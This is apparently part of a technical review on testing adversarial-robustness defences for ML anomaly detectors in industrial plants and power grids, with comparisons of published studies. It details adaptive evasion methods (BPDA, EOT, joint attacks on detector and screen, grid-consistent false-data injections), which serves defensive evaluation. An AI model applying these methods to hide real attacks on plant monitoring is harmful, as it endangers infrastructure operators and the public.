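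An adaptive test runs on the evaluator's own model and recordings, and covers every step from the raw readings to the alarm. The threat model still sets the budget and which signals the attacker can change. The evaluator changes only how the algorithm searches for a perturbation, and the best method depends on the defence.

Smooth preprocessing steps such as moving averages, projections and denoising autoencoders have usable gradients, so an attacker can include them when computing the attack. A moving average shrinks alternating changes but lets a steady offset through, so an attack computed through it tends to push neighbouring readings in the same direction. If a steady offset within the perturbation budget fools the detector, the filter gives no protection against this attacker.

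**Rounding and other steps without a useful gradient.** Here the evaluator can use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), one of the techniques from the 2018 work. The software runs the real preprocessing g when it calculates the score, but treats g as if it returned its input unchanged when it calculates the gradient. To hide an attack with score s, each step is

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ − α · sign(∇s(z)) ), with z = g(xₖ)

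If g rounds to the nearest 10 mm, ordinary PGD never changes the input. With BPDA, the attacker can keep lowering a level of 523.4 mm by α at each step, and once it drops below 515 mm, the detector receives 510 mm. If g changes the input more drastically, a small network trained to approximate g can supply the gradient.

*Keep It Real* (2025) shows why it helps to try both real and approximate gradients. It tests defences that compress and reconstruct an image to remove perturbations. One of them, Hyperprior, withstood attacks that used real gradients, computed through the defence, but failed against black-box attacks and BPDA, which approximates the gradients. Another defence remained fairly accurate under all the attacks. Real gradients were usually the most effective against it, but BPDA sometimes worked better at the largest perturbation budget.

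**Random defences.** The gradient for a single random draw can be misleading, so the evaluator averages it over many draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT):

g̅ = (1/N) · Σ ∇s(x, rᵢ), for draws r₁ to r_N

Suppose the gradient for one reading has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1 across draws. A single draw gives the correct sign only about 58% of the time, while the average of 50 draws gives it about 92% of the time but takes 50 times as much computation per step. Averaging applies to randomised smoothing and random padding, and to a changing pool of models if the evaluator can generate similar pools. The evaluator should measure the final recall on fresh draws, because a perturbation can overfit to the draws used to compute it.

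**Screening classifiers.** The attack has to silence the detector and the screen together. One suitable objective is to minimise

max( s_d − T_d, s_s − T_s )

where s_d and s_s are the scores of the detector and the screen, and T_d and T_s are their thresholds. An attack on the detector alone might bring its margin (score minus threshold) down to −0.3 but raise the screen's to 0.8, so the alarm still sounds. A joint attack might bring both to −0.1. If no attack within the budget brings both below zero, this is evidence that the screen adds real protection.

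The test should also cover any software shortcuts, such as the one that lets some inputs skip Olukola and Rahimi's screen. For a system like SAGE, the attack has to account for both the selector and the model it chooses.

The attacker's objective should also include the alarm rule's waiting times and running sums. Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019) gave an early example in *Adversarial Machine Learning Beyond the Image Domain*, using an LSTM that monitored the flow and level in SWaT's first tank. They hid a recorded overflow by falsifying the pump and valve states sent to the detector, and optimised these states over the whole attack because each one also affects later predictions. Both sensors' running sums stayed below the alarm limits during the attack, but the error spiked when the detector received the true states again. Alarms during the attack are therefore worth reporting separately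 from alarms afterwards, when the damage may already be done.

The evaluator should add at least one transfer attack and one query-based attack, whatever the defence. A query-based attack tries many changes and keeps those that lower the detector's score, so gradient masking does not stop it. It also suits models such as random forests, which have no gradients.

### Signs that the attack is failing

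High recall under attack can mean that the detector is robust or that the attack algorithm doesn't work. Some patterns point to the second explanation:

| Warning sign | Reason for concern |
|---|---|
| PGD does no better than random search | A useful gradient should find more damaging changes than chance does. |
| One FGSM step does more damage than many PGD steps | PGD can search the same range of changes more carefully. |
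| A black-box attack beats a white-box attack | An attacker who knows the weights can also do everything that one without them can. |
| Recall stays high at a huge budget | With enough budget, the attacker can replace the window with a recorded normal one, so recall should fall to about the false-alarm rate. |
| More steps or random restarts never help | The search may be stuck, for example because most gradients are zero. |

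In one case in the automotive study, a black-box attack beat a white-box one. Without perturbations, the study's long GRU caught every message in an attack that falsified the engine speed. DeepFool perturbations computed directly on the GRU lowered recall only to 0.99, but those computed on a simple feed-forward network lowered it to 0.15. The average size of the transferred changes rounds to 0.00 on a 0-to-1 scale, so tiny changes that fool the GRU exist, but the direct attack failed to find them.

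*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) traces a similar failure to saturated outputs, the rounding problem described under adversarial training. It reports attacks on neural networks that classify marks on ballots. The networks were often so confident that the gradients became zero, and against one of them, a version of PGD did not become steadily more damaging as the budget grew. A modified loss function solved the problem.

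Saturated outputs like these might also explain part of a recent result on intrusion detectors. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) tested about 2,200 configurations of feed-forward networks on network traffic. Attacks succeeded least often against networks with few layers, a reduced set of input features and ReLU activation, which outputs zero for any negative input. The paper proposes this design as a substitute for adversarial training.

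PGD and BIM generally did more damage than FGSM in these tests, which is reassuring. But all three need gradients, and the networks with 30 or more features had F1 scores of at least 0.995 on clean traffic, so many of their outputs may be saturated. ReLU units can also block gradients. Running a query-based attack, and running PGD on the score before it is converted to a probability, would show how much of the advantage is real.

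Some warning signs have simpler explanations than gradient masking. In Nasir and colleagues' test, the explanation is that the PGD steps were too small. In SAGE's main comparison, every defence scores the same against BIM and PGD on all four datasets, perhaps because the software ran PGD without a random start, which would make it the same algorithm as BIM and leave eight distinct attacks rather than nine.

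If recall stops falling after hundreds of attack steps, one possible explanation is that the search has converged. This explanation is more convincing when restarts, a different loss function and a query-based attack all end at about the same recall.

### Four attackers on the same power-grid detector

Hoque and colleagues' tests of their random forest on recorded power-grid data show how much the choice of attack can matter. Each attacker could change the permitted features by up to 0.10 standard deviations:

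- Random search tries random changes to the physical measurements on the forest.
- PGD transfer computes changes on a two-layer neural network and applies them to the forest.
- The adaptive attacker queries the forest itself and adjusts the changes to its decision boundary.
- The joint attacker is also adaptive, but alters the network-traffic features as well.

Hoque and colleagues retrained the forest on perturbed windows and report these macro-F1 scores. On clean data, the undefended forest scored 0.96.

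| Attack | Undefended | Adversarially trained | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.14 |
| PGD transfer | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Adaptive | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.15 |
| Joint | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.21 |

PGD did no better than random search against the undefended forest, which Hoque and colleagues attribute to gradient masking. A forest's output changes in jumps, so PGD had to use gradients from the neural network, and these were evidently a poor guide to the forest's weak points. Testing with PGD alone would have put the undefended forest's score at 0.80, well above its 0.67 against the adaptive attacker.

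Under the weak attacks, the trained forest also appears to perform almost as well as it does without an attack, with a score of 0.93. The adaptive attacker lowers this to 0.82 and the joint attacker to 0.55, but the gain from training does not shrink. Testing with weak attacks underestimated the damage to both models, so here it overstated the trained forest's robustness more than the benefit of training.

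That conclusion depends on whether the adaptive attacks were run again on the adversarially trained forest, which the paper does not state. If the attackers reused perturbations found on the undefended forest, the trained forest's scores only measure its performance against a static attack and are probably too high. The paper also gives no false-alarm rate for the trained forest, and gains in macro-F1 do not measure evasion alone.

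All four attackers edit the detector's input freely, so Hoque and colleagues ran a second test that allowed only feasible changes. In this test, on a simulated IEEE 14-bus system, the attacker could add only injections of the form a = Hc. The researchers trained a new forest on 1,200 normal sets of measurements and 1,200 sets with such injections.

The attacker fixed the error to be caused in one part of the estimated state, so every successful evasion still caused that error. An evolution strategy then varied the rest of c. In each of eight generations, it produced a group of candidates and kept the one that the forest scored as least likely to be an attack, which became the starting point for the next generation. With some power lines unmetered, recall fell to 0.26.

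Hoque and colleagues then added feasible injections to the training data, including evasions found by the same kind of search. Recall under attack rose from 0.26 to 0.53, while macro-F1 on clean data fell from 0.89 to 0.84. This test provides better evidence than the first because it measures missed attacks directly and its injections satisfy the grid equations, at least in the DC model.

Still, the trained forest misses 47% of the injections. The search ran for only eight generations, and a longer one might find more evasions. The forest may also do worse against a different search method, since part of its training data came from this one.

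### How a stronger attack changes the gain

In the worked comparison from the previous section, recall at ε = 0.05 was 0.30 for the undefended model and 0.66 for the defended one. Suppose both numbers came from PGD computed on the model under test, and the evaluator also tries a static attack and a query-based attack on the defended model. All numbers are again invented.

| Test of the defended model | Defended recall | Gain |
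|---|---|---|
| Perturbations replayed from the undefended model | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| PGD on the defended model | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| PGD and query-based attack combined | 0.45 | 0.15 |

In the combined test, a window counts as detected only if the detector flags it under both attacks. Of the 200 attack windows, 68 escape detection under PGD and 80 under the query-based attack. These counts both include the 38 windows that escape under both attacks, so 68 + 80 − 38 = 110 windows escape under at least one. Combined recall is therefore 90/200 = 0.45, compared with 0.66 under PGD alone and 0.60 under the query-based attack alone. Reporting only the separate recalls, or their average, would hide the lower combined recall.

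The gain falls to 0.15 only if adding the query-based attack does not lower the undefended model's recall further. That is plausible, because PGD usually works well on undefended models, but the evaluator has to check it. If the combined attacks lowered undefended recall to 0.25, the gain would be 0.20.

A smaller gain is also harder to distinguish from chance. If the 200 windows come from ten attacks, with the same correlation as before, the 95% interval for the gain is about 0.15 ± 0.30. The interval for the gain of 0.36 measured with PGD alone stayed just above zero, but this one includes zero, so the stronger test no longer shows that the defence helps.

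## Choosing between defences: what side-by-side studies show

Testing with a weak attack can also make the worse of two defences look better. Three studies compare adversarial training with an input defence on the same data. Adversarial training performs better in two, and an autoencoder performs better in the third. Most of the disagreement probably comes from how each study trained and tested its defences.

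### Five defences on a simulated chemical plant

In the broadest and oldest comparison, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, Pozdnyakov, Kovalenko and colleagues (2024) trained a GRU, a TCN and an MLP on the Tennessee Eastman process. Each network reads 32 time steps from 52 signals and classifies them as normal or as one of 28 faults. These are process faults, not attacks, and the accuracy score counts mistaking one fault for another as an error. The study therefore shows how well each defence protects a sequence classifier, but not how many attacks a plant would miss.

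The inputs are in standard deviations, and the attacker can change each of the 1,664 values in a window by up to ε. The six attacks are FGSM, PGD, DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner, random noise that moves every value up or down by ε, and a transfer attack. In the last, the attacker trains an MLP to imitate the model's outputs and runs FGSM on that MLP.

The five defences work as follows:

- Adversarial training uses PGD, with budgets drawn at random from a range up to 0.30.
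- An autoencoder removes noise from the input, and the classifier trains on its output.
- Quantisation rounds each signal to one of 32 values.
- Gradient regularisation penalises steep changes in the model's output.
- Distillation trains a second network on softened output probabilities from the first.

Pozdnyakov and colleagues also propose combining rounding with adversarial training. The table gives per cent accuracy under the most damaging of the six attacks, for the GRU and then the TCN. The "near-clean" column uses the smallest random noise as a stand-in for clean data, because the study gives no clean scores for the defended GRU.

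| Defence | Near-clean | ε = 0.015 | ε = 0.06 | ε = 0.15 | ε = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 / 89 | 50 / 55 | 41 / 42 | 26 / 31 | 14 / 19 |
| Adversarial training | 76 / 77 | 76 / 77 | 75 / 76 | 75 / 75 | 72 / 72 |
| Autoencoder | 76 / 75 | 76 / 75 | 74 / 74 | 67 / 66 | 52 / 53 |
| Quantisation | 81 / 82 | 80 / 80 | 58 / 54 | 50 / 39 | 39 / 29 |
| Gradient regularisation | 79 / 79 | 78 / 79 | 43 / 50 | 26 / 22 | 12 / 5 |
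| Distillation | 86 / 91 | 56 / 52 | 47 / 41 | 39 / 32 | 32 / 23 |
| Combination | 87 / 86 | 77 / 78 | 62 / 68 | 45 / 48 | 39 / 42 |

Quantisation does best at ε = 0.015, but adversarial training is ahead from ε = 0.03. On the level sensor used earlier, with a standard deviation of 120 mm, those budgets are 1.8 mm and 3.6 mm, so a difference of 1.8 mm could change which of the two defences to choose.

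Adversarial training lowered the TCN's accuracy on clean data from 90% to 77%, more than doubling its error rate. The autoencoder also lowered accuracy to 77%, and quantisation lowered it to 82%.

The lost 13 points may come mostly from subtle faults. The adversarially trained models lose very little accuracy as ε grows, and the TCN stays 76% accurate even when each signal can take only four values. Both results suggest that large shifts in the signals are enough to classify about three quarters of the windows, and that adversarial training makes the models misclassify many of the rest. Results for each fault would show whether this is true. This matters for a plant detector because the subtle cases would include slow attacks.

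### Scores that a better attack could lower

Pozdnyakov and colleagues assume that a white-box attacker can also access the defence, so they probably ran the attacks on each defended model. But they don't say that they adapted any attack to the rounding or the autoencoder, and some of the attacks clearly failed. The table shows the GRU's accuracy in per cent at ε = 0.30.

| Defence | Random noise | Transfer | FGSM | PGD |
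|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 76 | 75 | 74 | 72 |
| Autoencoder | 73 | 52 | 59 | 74 |
| Quantisation | 50 | 45 | 39 | 51 |
| Distillation | 43 | 34 | 83 | 82 |
| Combination | 77 | 68 | 77 | 39 |

Adversarial training is the only defence against which the attacks rank as expected, with PGD doing the most damage and random noise the least. Against distillation, random noise does far more damage than PGD, a clear case of gradient masking, which Pozdnyakov and colleagues acknowledge. Against quantisation and the autoencoder, PGD does no more damage than random noise.

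Including the autoencoder in the attack may not be enough. *GRILL* (2025) found that gradient attacks on autoencoders often stop too early because the gradient vanishes in layers that shrink some directions of the input almost to zero. Restoring the gradient in those layers made the attacks considerably more damaging. An autoencoder that survives ordinary PGD may therefore still be vulnerable, and its 52% in the transfer test is an upper limit on its robustness.

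The study supports choosing PGD-based adversarial training over the other four defences from ε = 0.03 upwards, if the plant's operators can accept worse performance on clean data. It did not test a query-based attack, which could still lower the score.

### Rounding combined with adversarial training

Combining adversarial training with rounding should let each method reduce the other's main drawback. Adversarial training at a large perturbation budget lowers accuracy on clean data, while coarse rounding discards useful detail. Pozdnyakov and colleagues perturb the training windows with FGSM at ε = 0.1 and then round them, which should weaken the perturbations enough for the model to keep learning the faults. The TCN was 89% accurate on clean data with 256 values per signal, compared with 79% with 32. The main results exceed 79%, so they must come from the 256-value version.

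Rounding this finely can hardly remove the perturbations. If a signal spans eight standard deviations, 256 values are about 0.03 apart, so a change of 0.1 moves a reading by three or four steps. Used alone, this rounding left clean accuracy at 90%, which also suggests it changes the readings very little.

The FGSM training is a more serious problem. A TCN trained this way without rounding kept its clean accuracy of 90%, while PGD training at the same budget lowered it to 78%. But Pozdnyakov and colleagues report that a model trained at ε = 0.1 was not protected at 0.05 or 0.2. A model that withstood all changes of up to 0.1 would also withstand changes of 0.05, so this one had probably learned to recognise shifts of exactly 0.1, as happens in catastrophic overfitting.

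The combination shows the same pattern. At ε = 0.30 the GRU is 77% accurate under FGSM but 39% under PGD. Pozdnyakov and colleagues mention this weakness at large budgets, but PGD already lowers the GRU's accuracy to 62% at ε = 0.06. The combination is a reasonable choice only if the attacker is limited to perturbations of about 0.015 standard deviations. At that limit it roughly matches PGD training under attack and is about ten points better on nearly clean data.

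A more useful experiment would compare PGD training with and without rounding. The main results also omit FGSM training without rounding, so they cannot show how much the rounding contributes.

### Cleaning images of power-grid traffic

Acharya and colleagues found the opposite ranking. Their smart-grid classifier, which reads network sessions as images, monitors traffic in DNP3, a protocol that utilities use to control remote grid equipment. The classifier is not strictly a sequence model.

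The strongest published comparison uses the momentum iterative method (MIM), a version of BIM in which each step also follows the direction of earlier gradients. At ε = 0.1, the macro-F1 scores were:

| Defence | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| None | about 0.5 |
| Adversarial training | 0.7 |
| U-Net autoencoder | about 0.90 |
| RDU-Net autoencoder | about 0.92 |

A U-Net is an autoencoder with shortcuts that carry fine detail past its narrow middle layer, and RDU-Net is a variant of it. RDU-Net did better under lighter attacks, but U-Net did better on normal images and under heavier attacks.

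The published code suggests that the test was static. Acharya and colleagues describe one script that computes perturbed images from the trained classifiers. The scripts that train the autoencoders and the adversarially trained classifier need those images, and another script then evaluates the images already generated. None of the listed steps computes an attack through an autoencoder and the classifier together. Such a test may still have been run, but the 0.92 is best read as the score against an attacker who does not know about the autoencoder.

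The ranking could easily change against an attacker who does know. The 0.7 for adversarial training is also uncertain, because it comes from training on a fixed set of stored images. Both scores would probably fall, and the published results don't show which would fall further.

The attack also changes pixels freely. Each pixel represents part of a packet, so many of the perturbed images may correspond to messages that no grid device would accept.

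Acharya and colleagues also use the autoencoders as screens, flagging an image when its reconstruction differs too much from the original. The AUROC was 0.914 for RDU-Net and 0.865 for U-Net. As with Olukola and Rahimi's screen, a high AUROC does not guarantee good results at the working threshold, so a plant's operators would need to know what share of perturbed sessions the screen catches at a false-alarm rate they can accept.

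### Predicting wind-turbine faults

*Cyber-attack resilient data-driven approaches for early fault prediction system for wind turbines* (Tusher, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) compares an LSTM fed by an autoencoder with an adversarially trained LSTM. The models predict whether a turbine will have a fault in 30 minutes. The data are 11 months of ten-minute records from a 3 MW turbine in Ireland.

The simulated intruder falsifies measurements, mainly wind speed, by multiplying them by 1.4, 1.6 or 1.8. A scaling attack changes five consecutive records at a time, and a pulse attack changes one. Each attack falsifies 40% of the test data, while a mixed attack falsifies 20% with each method. The table gives the LSTM's accuracy.

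| Test | Undefended | Autoencoder | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.943 | 0.901 | 0.943 |
| Mixed attack, values × 1.4 | 0.859 | 0.894 | 0.940 |
| Mixed attack, values × 1.8 | 0.804 | 0.889 | 0.937 |

Adversarial training recovers nearly all the lost accuracy without reducing performance on clean data. The autoencoder also keeps the score stable, but that score starts four points lower.

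However, these changes are fixed patterns placed at random times, not optimised against any model. The training data for the second LSTM contained the same patterns, with values multiplied by 1.6, so the study measures whether a model can learn to ignore a known kind of false data.

Tusher and colleagues tested the models on one pattern they had not trained on by adding random amounts to the readings. The adversarially trained LSTM stayed above 90% accuracy. Without a matching score for the undefended LSTM, the result doesn't show whether adversarial training helped.

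They recommend XGBoost as the most robust model and report that it stayed above 98.9% accuracy under severe attack, but this is true only of scaling attacks. With values multiplied by 1.8, adversarial training raised XGBoost's accuracy under scaling from 96.3% to 99.0%, but left it at about 96% under pulse and mixed attacks. The mixed score is also hard to explain because it equals the pulse score. Half of the falsified records in the mixed attack use scaling, which no longer harms the model, so the mixed score should lie about halfway between the scaling and pulse scores.

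Recall is no more informative than accuracy, because the two are almost identical in nearly every test under attack. This would happen if the software averaged recall over faulty and normal records, weighted by their number, so the reported recall probably does not measure the share of faults that the model predicts. The summary gives a 28% loss of recall, but the largest drop in the detailed results is about 14 points.

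The clean scores may be too high as well. Only 1.1% of the records precede a fault, so Tusher and colleagues created artificial fault records by interpolating between similar real ones until the two classes were equal in size. They describe this step before splitting the data into training and validation sets. If they worked in that order, the evaluation data contained near-copies of training records.

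### Why the rankings differ

The defences trained on different data in each study:

| Study | Autoencoder trained on | Adversarial training used | Test used | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pozdnyakov and colleagues | Windows with random noise | PGD over a range of budgets | Six attacks, four of them white-box | Adversarial training |
| Acharya and colleagues | Stored perturbed images | Stored perturbed images | Apparently stored perturbed images | Autoencoder |
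| Tusher and colleagues | Clean data only | The test's own patterns of false data | Fixed patterns | Adversarial training |

In the wind-turbine study, only the adversarially trained LSTM had been trained on the kind of false data used in the test. In the grid study, both defences had been trained on perturbed images, and the autoencoder benefited more from them. This is plausible because small changes spread over an image leave enough intact detail nearby to reconstruct the original. A wind speed multiplied by 1.8 for 50 minutes leaves no correct reading nearby, so an autoencoder must infer the true speed from other signals, such as power and blade angle.

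The two results are therefore compatible, but neither gives a general ranking of autoencoders and adversarial training, because neither tests an attacker who adapts. The Tennessee Eastman results are better evidence, since they cover several kinds of attack and many budgets on two sequence models. In those results, adversarial training leads by only one or two points at ε = 0.06, but by about 20 at ε = 0.30.

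*Adversarial Machine Learning in Industrial IoT*, a review of 50 studies, is less favourable to adversarial training. It ranks adversarial training among the defences that need the fewest resources, but also among the least robust to new or adaptive attacks. It rates runtime monitoring and layered defences as stronger but more resource-intensive. This ranking reflects the general characteristics of each type of defence, not tests against the same attacker. The review also criticises the studies for using different datasets and simplified threat models.

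### What combined defences add

Acharya and colleagues found that adversarial training combined with an autoencoder protected best against stronger attacks. Two other projects on network traffic combine the same kinds of defence. *An enhanced ensemble defense framework for boosting adversarial robustness* retrains the classifier on adversarial examples, noisy data and softened labels, then cleans each input with a denoising autoencoder. It generates its test perturbations on a substitute classifier, so its results apply to transfer attacks.

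*RobEns* combines rounding with adversarial training. Rounding raised accuracy under attack by 5% to 80%. It worked better against query-based attacks than against transfer attacks, where rounding alone helped only slightly. This is probably because rounding hides how the output responds to small trial changes, and transfer attacks do not rely on that information. The same weakness appeared in the Tennessee Eastman tests, where the transfer attack lowered the quantised GRU's accuracy to 58% at ε = 0.06, while PGD lowered it only to 80%.

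Combining defences can also do harm. Pozdnyakov and colleagues cite earlier work that found many protection methods incompatible. To justify a combination, an evaluator needs results for four systems: the undefended detector, each defence alone, and both together. Suppose recall under an adaptive attack is 0.30 with no defence, 0.66 with adversarial training, 0.45 with an autoencoder and 0.68 with both (invented numbers). Adding the autoencoder to adversarial training then raises recall by only 0.02, which hardly justifies maintaining a second network.

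### A decision table

For each common situation, the table gives a defence to try first and a test for it. Every test uses a false-alarm rate fixed in advance, with the defence switched on.

| Detector and data | Main constraint | Defence to try first | Test it must pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, GRU, 1D-CNN or TCN with labelled attacks | Attacker may know the weights | PGD-based adversarial training over a range of budgets | PGD and a query-based attack on the new model, at half, one and two times the expected budget |
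| Classifier with labelled attacks | Little room for false alarms or missed undisguised attacks | PGD-based training up to the expected budget only, with clean windows in every batch | No significant loss of recall on any type of undisguised attack, and a clear gain under PGD |
| Classifier with labelled attacks | A few milliseconds per decision | Adversarial training, which adds no delay | PGD and a query-based attack, with delay measured on the plant's hardware |
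| Normal-only detector, no labelled attacks | Unknown attack types | A second detector that uses different evidence, then training on invented attacks | Sign-reversed PGD against both detectors, on simulated attacks unlike the invented ones |
| Detector that the plant cannot retrain | A second or more per decision | A denoising autoencoder, trained on attack windows if there are any | An attack through autoencoder and detector together, a transfer attack, and recall on undisguised attacks |
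| Any detector | Proof required, attacker limited to a few sensors | Randomised smoothing on those sensors | Certified recall at the required radius |
| Any detector | Attacker cannot obtain the model | A regularly replaced pool of models | Transfer from a substitute trained on the same data, and a white-box test to show the cost of a leak |
| Grid detector facing a = Hc injections | The residual contains no trace | A detector that reads the measurements, trained on feasible injections | A long search restricted to a = Hc, using a different method from the one in training |

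The first row has the most support from side-by-side tests. The advice for normal-only detectors has the least, because none of the three studies includes one. Where two rows apply, the stricter test applies. For example, an operator who has labelled attacks but cannot tolerate false alarms may find that no version of adversarial training passes. Keeping the undefended detector and restricting access to the sensor data is then better than installing a defence whose alarms operators will learn to ignore.

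A detector that passes its test will not stay robust indefinitely, because engineers replace pumps and recalibrate sensors, and demand changes with the seasons. Ordinary retraining on new data may undo the effect of adversarial training, so each retraining should repeat the adversarial steps, the threshold setting and the attack tests. Any autoencoder or screen also needs retraining, or it will treat the new normal operation as an error.

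Engineers also need to recalculate the budget, ε, when the level's standard deviation changes. A change of 12 mm is ε = 0.1 when the standard deviation is 120 mm, but ε = 0.075 if it grows to 160 mm. Keeping ε at 0.1 would then train and test the detector against changes of 16 mm. Before switching to a retrained model, engineers can run it and the old one on the same recorded attacks. The comparison also offers some protection against an intruder who has inserted false readings into the new training data.

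Independent rule checks are worth keeping with every defence in the table, even though Jia and colleagues showed that an attacker can search for inputs that pass the checks. They are most useful when they read values directly from the PLCs, because an intruder who falsifies only the detector's data then cannot change the values the rules check. Engineers should review the rules' limits whenever the process changes, and count the rules' false alarms together with the detector's.
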